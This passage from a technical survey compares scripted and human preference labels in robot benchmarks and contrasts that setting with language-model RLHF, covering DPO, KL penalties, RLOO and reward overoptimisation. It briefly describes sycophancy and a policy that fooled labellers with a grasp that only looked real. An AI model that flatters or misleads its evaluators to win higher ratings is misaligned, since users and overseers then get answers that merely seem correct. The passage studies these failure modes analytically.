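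Two methods with equal label budgets may have trained for different numbers of simulation steps. In B-Pref, PEBBLE warmed up for 10,000 steps and PrefPPO for 32,000. On Walker, PEBBLE received new labels every 20,000 steps and PrefPPO every 32,000. With 1,000 labels in sessions of 100, labelling therefore lasted roughly 200,000 steps for PEBBLE and 320,000 for PrefPPO. B-Pref compared the two after their returns had levelled off, which shows how well each performs with a given number of labels but not how much simulation it needs. The difference may not matter with a fast simulator, but it would on a physical robot. A paper can cover both cases by plotting return against labels with the steps held fixed, and against steps with the labels held fixed.

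### What recent papers report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use far fewer than 100 runs. Li, Kethireddy and Das used five runs per setting in their main study of patterned errors, and one run for their larger vision-language models. Colaço Carr and colleagues used 10, and most of Bakshi and Bose's averages come from 10 to 20 runs. *RLDiscover* generally used three.

Li, Ge and colleagues give readers enough information to judge their results. They report the standard deviation for each result, the version of each Gym task (version 5), the training length and the number of candidates. They also calculate that six of the nine gains they obtained when starting from the stronger public code are smaller than the combined standard deviation of the two scores. The median gain on those nine tasks was 2.6%, compared with the 39.8% they report for the 17 tasks where they started from their own code.

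*PrefPoE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 321% increase in return over ordinary PPO on version 4 of HalfCheetah, from 1,276 to 5,375. (The "preferences" in the title are the algorithm's own estimates of which actions are better than average, and no teacher is involved.) Ordinary PPO got 1,724 in *RLDiscover* and averaged 3,043 in one of Henderson and colleagues' tests. Compared with 3,043, the gain would be 77%. This is only a rough check because the task versions and training lengths differ, but it shows why the raw returns are more useful than the percentage.

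### A reporting checklist

A paper that reports returns on these benchmarks should:

- State the number of independent runs, and whether each one had new labels and a new reward network.
- Publish the return of every run, say what the error bars show, and give an interval for the difference between methods.
- Choose the checkpoint by a rule fixed in advance, and re-run any winner with new seeds.
- Describe how each method was tuned, on which tasks, and whether the researchers used the true return.
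- Give raw returns next to normalised ones, with the returns and run counts of the reference agent and the random policy.
- Count all the pairs shown to the teacher, including skipped pairs and those used for validation or tuning.
- Report the simulator steps for each method, including any warm-up.
- Name the task version and say whether episodes can end early.
- For offline data, include agents trained on uninformative rewards.

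## Scripted labels compared with human labels

The 2017 study compared human labels with scripted ones on eight simulated robots, but did only one run with human labels on each. Later studies did more runs and mostly used D4RL, whose recordings are fixed, so researchers can collect human labels once and reuse them.

### The same recordings with two sets of labels

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled pairs of Hopper and Walker2d clips themselves and used an oracle teacher for the scripted labels. They labelled 500 pairs for each medium-replay dataset and 100 for each medium-expert dataset. Each clip had 100 steps and played as a three-second video, and the human labeller could call a tie. They report that no medium-replay dataset took more than ten minutes to label. That is at most 1.2 seconds per pair, less than the length of one clip, so either the figure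 is wrong or they often decided before the video had finished.

They trained three kinds of reward model on each set of labels. The plain network scores one step at a time, as in the 2017 system. The second model, an LSTM, has a memory, so its score for a step can depend on what happened earlier in the clip. The third is their own Preference Transformer, which uses the type of network behind modern language models. It replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one:

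$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat{r}_t$$

The reward r̂ₜ depends on every step up to t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. The model can therefore give a stumble more weight than the ordinary steps around it, as a person watching the clip might.

IQL then trained the policies, with eight runs per setting. These are the average D4RL scores:

| Dataset | Labels | Plain network | LSTM | Transformer | True reward |
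|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | Script | 62.8 | 72.3 | 94.2 | 83.1 |
| | Human | 11.6 | 57.9 | 84.5 | |
| Hopper-medium-expert | Script | 80.0 | 86.0 | 39.1 | 73.6 |
| | Human | 57.8 | 38.6 | 69.0 | |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | Script | 65.7 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| | Human | 72.1 | 77.0 | 71.3 | |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | Script | 110.0 | 110.4 | 110.0 | 107.8 |
| | Human | 108.3 | 110.4 | 110.1 | |

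Averaged over the four datasets, the plain network scored 79.6 with scripted labels and 62.4 with human labels. The LSTM fell from 85.6 to 71.0, while the transformer rose from 80.1 to 83.7. Tests with scripted labels alone would have favored the LSTM and shown almost no difference between the other two, although the transformer led the plain network by 21 points with human labels.

Nearly all of this comes from Hopper. On Walker2d-medium-expert, every reward model scored between 108 and 110 with either kind of label. Li, Misra and colleagues got 106 on that dataset with a reward of zero, so it is of very little use for comparing labels. On Hopper-medium-expert, the standard errors are about 8 to 13 points, so the smaller gaps are unreliable.

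The plain network's drop from 62.8 to 11.6 on Hopper-medium-replay is much too large to be explained by policy seeds. Its human-label runs had a standard deviation of 30.3, which would fit seven runs scoring about 1 and one scoring about 86. If so, the human labels made training fail in most runs, and no run scored near the average of 11.6. But all eight runs used the same 500 pairs, and another 500 might have given a different result.

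### Where people and the script disagree

Kim and colleagues also measured how often their own labels matched the script's. They plot the agreement rate for each task, describe disagreement as "quite high" on all of them, and warn that evaluation with a scripted teacher "can generate misleading information".

The agreement rate between scripted and human labels is hard to interpret unless a second person labels the same pairs, because two people would also disagree on some of them. Disagreements over nearly equal clips do little harm. If a person calls a tie, the scripted label will almost certainly differ, since the oracle outputs a tie only when the two clips have exactly equal total rewards.

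Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Labellers had to mark Hopper down for an unsteady landing even if it had travelled further, and to use distance only when the clips were otherwise about equal. Hopper's built-in reward has no term for a steady landing. Suppose one 100-step clip shows Hopper lunging forward at 3 metres per second, about to fall, and another shows it hopping steadily at 2. Their true rewards are about 400 and 300, so the script ranks the lunge higher, while a labeller following the instructions would choose the steady hop. For Walker2d, labellers also had to mark down walking on one leg, which is how PEBBLE's agent had earned the maximum score on a similar robot. People and the script had also applied different criteria on Ant in 2017.

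All scores in the table use the true reward, even for agents trained on human labels. Kim and colleagues justify this by saying that the labellers were experts who knew the tasks. But an agent that gives up some speed for steadier landings, in line with the instructions, loses points for it. A lower score with human labels could therefore mean that the reward model learned badly or that it learned what the labellers wanted.

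One way around this is to have people judge the trained agents. Kim and colleagues did so on AntMaze, where an Ant must navigate a maze. They watched pairs of episodes without knowing which agent had produced which, and preferred the agents trained with the transformer to those trained with the other two models. They also used 300 human comparisons to teach Hopper a double backflip. An agent trained with the plain network failed to learn it, because a reward computed from one step at a time cannot depend on the number of rotations completed.

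### Judging by regret

People might also disagree with the script when they care about exactly the same reward, because they may not judge a clip by adding it up. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. In a simulator without randomness, the regret of a clip is

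$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Here V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from state s onwards. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is the best one. The probability of preferring clip 1 is a logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's.

For example, a robot might lose 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips, each two steps long, both start five steps from the goal. In the first, the robot walks towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the second, it walks in the opposite direction and ends seven steps away.

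| | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the goal | −2 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Walks away from the goal | −2 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

A teacher who judges by summed reward has no preference between these clips, while one who judges by regret picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

Summed reward and regret can favour opposite clips. Suppose a Hopper episode has 200 steps left and the best policy earns 4 points per step. One 50-step clip starts from steady hopping, earns 200 points by lunging, and ends in a position from which Hopper will certainly fall, with only 10 more points to come. Its regret is 800 − (200 + 10) = 590. Another clip starts with a stumble, from which the best policy could still earn 700 points. Hopper earns 100 points while recovering and ends up hopping steadily, with 600 still available, so the regret is 700 − (100 + 600) = 0. The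 lunge has the higher summed reward, but the recovery is preferred under the regret rule because its regret is lower. If both clips showed steady hopping throughout, the start and end values would nearly cancel and the two rules would mostly agree.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people with a game about driving a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. They recruited players online, explained the rewards as sums of money, let them play, and then had each compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The cross-entropy loss on these preferences was 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Roughly speaking, the summed-reward model gave people's actual choices a probability of 54% and the regret model gave them 57%. Regret predicted the choices better but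 left most of the variation in them unexplained.

In a second, more direct test, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward. The script used in MuJoCo experiments doesn't account for this improvement because it counts only the reward inside the clip.

With roughly 18 to 90 human labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs purely to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than random behaviour.

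If people judge clips by regret and a researcher fits the usual formula to their choices, the network learns the advantage instead of the reward. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps, so the best fit gives each step its regret with the sign reversed, which is its advantage. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when researchers treat the advantage as a reward.

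Regret is harder to use than summed reward because it requires an estimate of V* for every reward function tried during training. It also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is probably easier for a van on a grid than for the movement of Hopper's joints. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says that regret describes human choices better, but that summed reward is still attractive because it is simpler and much research builds on it.

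### When scripted labels do worse

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where scripted labels gave worse results than human labels, so scripted labels are not always a best case.

DPPO trains a policy from preferences without a reward network. It first trains a network to predict which of two clips the teacher would prefer, then uses that network's predictions to label many more pairs from the recordings. It then trains the policy so that its actions are closer to those in the preferred clip of each pair than to those in the rejected one. DPPO measures this closeness as the distance between the policy's action and the recorded action at each recorded state, averaged over the clip.

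An and colleagues used the human labels from *Preference Transformer* for Hopper and Walker2d, and labelled HalfCheetah themselves. With these human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 over six datasets and five runs. The transformer reward model averaged 67.8 when IQL trained the policy and 62.2 when CQL did. With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version scored about the same as they had with human labels, but the CQL version's average fell sharply. An and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of label "should not be treated interchangeably".

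This drop is in the opposite direction to the plain network's drop on Hopper. The IQL and CQL agents learned from the same kind of reward model and the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain this drop. CQL may be more sensitive than IQL to flaws in a learned reward, as it was to a reward of zero on Walker2d-medium.

### Crowdsourced labels

Researchers who label their own clips know what the algorithm needs, but most people don't. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to label clips for 30 tasks. Nine of these were D4RL locomotion datasets, with 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips each. The workers got five worked examples and written rules much like those in *Preference Transformer*. The researchers checked the workers' labels against a set of pairs they had labelled themselves, and discarded labels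 that fell short. On a driving task, these measures raised the workers' agreement with the researchers to 98%. That figure measures how well the workers followed the researchers' rules, not how well they agreed with a script.

They trained policies with three offline algorithms, using three runs per setting. TD3+BC is a simple one that adds an imitation term to ordinary reinforcement learning. These are the average scores over the nine locomotion datasets:

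| Algorithm | Plain, script | Plain, crowd | Transformer, script | Transformer, crowd | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| TD3+BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 | 76.5 |

With IQL, switching from scripted to crowd labels changed the averages by less than a point. With TD3+BC, the switch lowered the plain network's average by 23 points and raised the transformer's by 8, which reversed their ranking, much as human labels had in *Preference Transformer*. The transformer's gain with CQL comes from one dataset, Hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 53.0 with crowd labels and 2.1 with scripted ones. On the other eight datasets, it averaged slightly higher with scripted labels (58.3) than with crowd labels (56.0).

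Yuan, Hao and colleagues suggest that scripts are short-sighted and that people judge a clip as a whole. They cite five Atari games on which crowd labels beat scripted ones. The margin was about 2 points or less on three of the games but much larger on Breakout, where crowd labels scored 33.5 and scripted labels 3.0.

Hopper-medium-replay shows how much the results depend on who ran the experiment. Every score below comes from a policy trained with IQL:

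| Study | Labels | Plain network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Script | 62.8 | 94.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Researchers | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| An and colleagues | Same researchers' labels | Not run | 59.7 |
| Yuan, Hao and colleagues | Script | 70.1 | 64.4 |
| Yuan, Hao and colleagues | Crowd | 87.1 | 22.7 |
| Yuan, Wang and colleagues | Same crowd's labels | 27.5 | 78.6 |

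The last row comes from *PrefMoE* and uses a different transformer, PrefMMT. With human labels, the plain network did very badly in *Preference Transformer* and the transformer did fine, while in *Uni-RLHF* the transformer did very badly and the plain network did fine. The plain network scored 87.1 in one study and 27.5 in another with the same source of labels and the same offline algorithm. The reward networks may explain some of this gap, since *Uni-RLHF* averages three networks and limits the size of their outputs, while *Preference Transformer* uses a single network with no limit. Because differences between studies can be larger than the effect of the labels, human and scripted labels can only be compared fairly within a study.

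### Why researchers still need scripts

Replacing a script with a person changes the criterion, the errors, the ties and the weight given to different moments at the same time. With a script, a researcher can change one of these at a time, as B-Pref does with its six teachers. Such tests could help explain the human results. If labels from a script that prioritizes stability reduce the plain network's performance on Hopper as much as human labels did, the criterion is probably responsible for the drop. A script could also judge clips by regret, using the critic of an agent trained on the true reward to estimate V*.

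Scripts can also generate a new set of labels for every run with almost no effort, and anyone can reproduce those labels exactly. Collecting a hundred new sets of human labels for the four datasets in *Preference Transformer* would require people to make 120,000 comparisons.

A stored set of human labels also helps little while the agent is still training in the simulator, because the new policy produces clips that nobody has labelled. Researchers who want human labels therefore tend to use offline datasets such as D4RL, where much of the agent's performance can come from the recordings rather than the labels. Yuan, Hao and colleagues did train a Walker to do repeated front flips in the simulator with 200 human comparisons, but they judged the result from videos.

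### Which findings survive human labels

Rankings of reward models are the clearest example of results that don't carry over from scripted to human labels. The method that performs best with an oracle teacher may do worse than another with human labels, and the best method can also depend on the offline algorithm. The studies disagree too much to say that transformers are better for human labels in general, but they show that a ranking based on scripted labels needs checking. The assumption that scripted labels set an upper limit on performance also failed, both for CQL and on Breakout.

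Later results support the main finding of the 2017 study. A few hundred human comparisons can be enough to train an agent about as well as the true reward does, at least from good recordings. The Preference Transformer, trained on its authors' labels, averaged 83.7 on the four locomotion datasets, compared with 84.4 for the true reward. The best evidence is its score of 84.5 on Hopper-medium-replay, where IQL does poorly when every reward is set to zero.

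Findings about noisy scripted labels carried over only partly to human labels. Yuan, Wang and colleagues adapted RIME, a filter built for randomly flipped labels, to the crowd labels from *Uni-RLHF*. On six locomotion datasets, it raised the average from 60.7 for the plain network to 67.3. On five robot-arm tasks with labels from ten people, it made almost no difference (62.5 against 62.7). The team suggests that the labels it rejected there were mostly for close comparisons and still contained useful information.

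They also flipped some of the crowd labels at random, which adds a controlled amount of error to the human disagreement. For every extra 10% of labels flipped, PrefMMT lost about 6.8 points, PrefMoE 3.4 and RIME 2.5. RIME started 10 points behind PrefMMT but had overtaken it by the time 20% of the labels were flipped, so its resistance to random errors extends to human data. Random flips do less damage to crowd labels than to clean ones, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. If 20% of the crowd's labels were already wrong, flipping 10% of all the labels at random would raise the error rate to only 26%.

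PrefMoE is designed for disagreement between labellers. It contains four reward models (experts) and a small network that weights them for each clip, so one expert can give higher reward to a stable gait while another rewards speed. Yuan, Wang and colleagues varied the number of people who supplied the labels from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of pairs fixed. PrefMoE's score hardly changed, but PrefMMT, which has a single expert, got much worse as the group grew. With 10 labellers, the two scored almost the same. An experiment with one scripted teacher would probably have missed most of PrefMoE's advantage, although scripted users with different tastes, like the 30 in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, might have revealed it.

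## How language-model preference learning differs in structure

Human labels make a robot experiment more like language-model training, but large differences remain. A chatbot can already write before anyone compares its answers, and no formula defines its goal.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This makes it fluent but not very good at answering questions. In an example from Lambert, the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers.

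Preferences come in only after that. Labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It again uses the Bradley-Terry model, but gives each answer y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y), whereas the robot version sums rewards over steps. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score higher.

### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

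The last stage has a second term that the usual locomotion set-up lacks. The policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to give some answer and β is 0.1, the penalty takes about 0.23 off that answer's reward. Without a penalty, the model's text tends to lose coherence as it exploits errors in the reward model.

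Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The best policy then gives B 45% of the time with β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. With no penalty, it always gives the top-scoring answer, even if many labellers preferred another. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse.

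Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. Rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, which leaves a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

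Here σ is the logistic function, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The KL penalty is now implicit. According to Raheja and Pochhi, it holds only at the optimum and doesn't constrain the policy during training, which helps explain why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

A randomly initialised Hopper policy has no behaviour worth preserving, so a penalty for moving away from its starting point would serve no purpose. TRPO and PPO limit each update, but they measure the change from a recent policy, so many small updates can still produce a completely different one. The closest equivalent to such a penalty in locomotion is the pessimism of offline algorithms, which keeps a policy near the recorded behaviour.

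A language model that stays near a good reference model will write good answers even if its reward model is poor. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared models by how often people preferred their answers to those of an older OpenAI system. The pre-trained model won 7% of the time, the fine-tuned model 44%, and a model trained further with PPO on human preferences 55%. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, before preference training began, so the fine-tuned model's score is the natural baseline for preference training, much as imitation is on D4RL.

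### The two settings side by side

| | Locomotion benchmark | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights, when training in the simulator | Pre-trained and fine-tuned model |
| Action | A few motor torques | A token, or a whole answer |
| What follows an action | The physics engine computes a new state | The token joins the text |
| When reward arrives | At every step | Usually once, at the end of the answer |
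| What the labeller compares | Two clips, usually from different states | Two answers to the same prompt |
| Limit on drift | None online; offline methods stay near the recordings | KL penalty, explicit or implicit |
| Number of comparisons | Hundreds to a few thousand | Often around 100,000 in public datasets |
| Goal | A short formula | What people want from an answer |
| Final test | True return | Judgements by people or models, or automatic checks |

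### The starting policy

Much of the work on training simulated robots from preferences deals with problems caused by starting with a random policy, such as the uninformative early clips that led PEBBLE to add a warm-up phase. A language model already gives competent answers when fine-tuning begins, so even the first labels concern the kind of text that developers want to improve. This may be why Ziegler and colleagues could collect all their labels in advance when training a model to write in a given style, while doing the same badly hurt the robots' performance in the 2017 experiments.

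Starting from a capable model also narrows exploration. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but only a few have much probability at each step after a given prompt. The model will rarely sample an answer to which its reference model assigns very low probability, however good that answer might be. In Hopper, the problem is closer to the reverse, since the policy tries many kinds of movement and almost none are useful.

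### Appending tokens and waiting for a reward

MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, or nearly so, once an episode has begun, and so is adding a token to a text. The two settings differ in how much the agent has to discover. An agent controlling Hopper has to try a torque to learn how it affects balance, whereas a language model's next state is the old text plus the new token.

The reward model also scores an answer only once it is complete. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that the problem therefore reduces to a bandit, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward. The prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. Learning a reward for locomotion is harder because the network must infer from one label per clip how much each of 50 steps contributed.

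Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices can't fix the value of a constant added to every score for that prompt. This constant is harmless in language-model training where each answer receives a single score. Adding 5 to every score gives long and short answers the same bonus, so it doesn't change which answers training favours. In Hopper, adding 5 to the reward at every step rewards the agent for surviving longer if episodes can end early. A fix for termination bias in Hopper therefore has no direct use in this kind of language-model training.

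Language models also have a length problem, but it has a different source. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, both people and AI judges tended to prefer longer answers. Using a learned reward to choose the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 characters to 570.

The bandit description fits best when a model gives a single answer. Training is more like control when the model searches the web or runs code, because the model then acts over many steps and has to respond to outside results it can't fully predict.

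### Whether language models need PPO's machinery

Researchers developed PPO with tasks like robot control in mind, and others adopted it in early work on language models. It can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic makes updates less noisy but introduces bias, because its estimates are imperfect. PPO also clips any update that would change the policy's probabilities too much.

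Ahmadian and colleagues removed parts of PPO one at a time. The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on its critic, and the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1, which uses the actual outcome, towards 0. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off helped slightly, if anything. Both results fit their argument that a model that starts out strong doesn't make the large, erratic updates that PPO is designed to prevent.

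They then tried REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that treats the whole answer as one action. It makes an answer more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. In a variant called RLOO, which needs no critic, the model writes k answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4, while the first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67.

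These are the percentages of answers that GPT-4 preferred to each dataset's reference answers. The last two columns use the same dialogue data but different pre-trained models.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
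| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

These results are stronger evidence against using a critic than they are for the size of the gaps. PPO's Llama model wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. A judge biased towards longer answers would score PPO lower, and such short answers also suggest that PPO had settled into a poor solution that better tuning might have avoided. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgements or study over-optimisation. Still, their results are a good reason not to choose a language-model algorithm by its ranking on MuJoCo, where the policy starts untrained and each action affects the states that follow.

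Comparing several answers to one prompt has since become common. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert covers alongside PPO and RLOO, also scores each answer against others in its group. The finding about clipping may be less general because it came from training on fresh samples. Systems that generate and train at the same time often use samples from a slightly older version of the model, which makes large mismatches between that version and the current one more likely.

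### Clips from different states, answers to one prompt

Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could reset the simulator to any state, so their clips generally began in different positions. They acknowledged that this makes a person's choice harder to interpret. For example, one Hopper may look worse because it started the clip off balance. When a labeller compares two language-model answers to the same prompt, the starting point is identical, so the labeller can attribute any difference to the answers.

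Judging by reward and judging by regret also give the same preference when the model answers a one-off question. Regret depends on the best total reward available at the start of a clip and on what remains possible at the end. Both answers start from the same prompt, and nothing follows either of them, so the one with the higher reward always has the lower regret. Knox and colleagues' objection to summing rewards is therefore stronger for Hopper than for one-off questions. The objection applies again in a long conversation, where an answer can be unhelpful in itself but make a better next answer possible, for instance by asking the user what they meant.

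### Coverage

In both settings, a learned reward is most reliable for behaviour similar to what people or scripts labelled. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the overlap between the labelled data and what a policy might do. If a policy gives a certain kind of answer half the time, but only one in a thousand answers in the dataset is of that kind, the ratio of the two frequencies is 500 and coverage is poor.

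Raheja and Pochhi report a theoretical result that methods learning only from a fixed set of comparisons, such as ordinary DPO, need good coverage of every policy they might learn, while online reinforcement learning needs good coverage only of the best policy. Online reinforcement learning needs less coverage because it generates its own answers and can score them with the reward model.

Collecting new labels along the way helps further. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that labels a new batch of its own answers after each update. Once a batch is large enough to move the policy in the right direction, the next batch contains better answers and is more informative. To bring the error down to ε, their bounds require a number of comparisons proportional to

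$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for fixed data}, \qquad \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ for new batches}$$

Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons with fixed data, but only a constant number of additional comparisons with new batches. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, though experiments with real language models also favoured new batches.

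### How complicated the goal is

Christiano and colleagues describe the rewards in their robot tasks as simple functions of distances, positions and velocities. They end their paper by hoping that reinforcement learning can one day serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

The policies can be simple too. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained robots with no neural network at all. Each motor torque was a weighted sum of the observations. For Hopper, with 11 observations and three motors, that is 33 weights, plus running averages that put the observations on a common scale. Their algorithm adds a small random change δ to the weights θ, runs an episode, subtracts the same change, runs another, and moves towards whichever did better:

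$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R} \sum_{k=1}^{b} \left[R(\theta + \nu\delta_k) - R(\theta - \nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

R is the return of an episode, σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns used in the update, b is the number of random changes the update uses, and α and ν set the step sizes. On Hopper, training reached a return of 3,120 after an average of 1,973 episodes, compared with 10,000 episodes for a neural network trained with TRPO.

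On HalfCheetah, linear policies had a return of 5,024 after 10 million steps, while soft actor-critic reached about 11,500. Over 100 seeds, the search for linear policies succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on Walker2d. It also tended to get stuck on policies that stood still until Mania and colleagues removed the survival bonus during training. Even so, a linear policy with 33 weights can make Hopper hop well. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht suggests that these benchmarks have more to do with exploiting approximations in MuJoCo than with learning to walk sensibly.

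Mania and colleagues used the true reward, so their result doesn't show directly how many labels a reward network needs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that language reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance. The 2017 robots learned to run from 700 comparisons. Human inconsistency can't account for the difference, because Gao and colleagues' labels came from another program and contained no deliberate errors. The number of labels that works for Hopper is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for a chatbot.

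### What a scripted label leaves out

An oracle teacher on Hopper always labels the segment with the higher true return as better, so its labels are correct by definition. People who judge text often disagree with each other. In the AlpacaFarm data, one person's choice matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which B-Pref's Mistake teacher imitates, but some comes from people wanting different things.

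Researchers can't always use pairwise labels to distinguish people with opposing tastes from people who answer at random. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while everyone in a second population ranks them at random. If each person compares one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. Asking people to rank all three answers would reveal the difference, because nobody in the first population puts B first or last. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that such hidden groups can't be identified from pairwise choices alone. Researchers can simulate users with different tastes, but those users differ only in ways the researchers thought of.

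The script also has all the information relevant to its judgement. A person comparing two medical answers or two long proofs may not know which is correct, and may choose the clearer or more confident one. A model trained on those choices learns to give answers that seem correct, whether or not they are. One form of this is sycophancy, which *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, defines as agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. The amount of sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training set-up.

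A Hopper policy can't win a better judgment from a scripted teacher through flattery or by misleading it about the robot's speed. Researchers could simulate limited knowledge by hiding part of the state from the teacher, but the standard benchmarks don't. People who label robot videos can be fooled, as they were by the gripper that only seemed to grasp its object, and they also disagree with the script about what counts as good walking. Both problems are narrower than the difficulty of judging a language model's answer on a subject the labeller doesn't understand.

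### A reward model as the known goal

Language-model researchers also wanted a true reward that they could measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher score, as an oracle teacher does. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

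The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The resulting curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more would make the results worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

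Larger proxies and more labels reduced the damage. In their experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and gave no better gold score for a given distance from the starting policy, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also used the formula to estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting new labels in k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score, but they didn't test this prediction.

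Experiments with a gold model, like those with a scripted teacher, can't detect when the labels differ from what people actually intend. Gao and colleagues distinguish this gap from the gap between the learned reward and the labels, and their experiment measures only the gap between the learned reward and the labels. If the gold model rates confident nonsense highly, a policy that produces it gets a high score.

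The design is still in use with bigger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derive a rule for how the achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons M and the permitted KL divergence K:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

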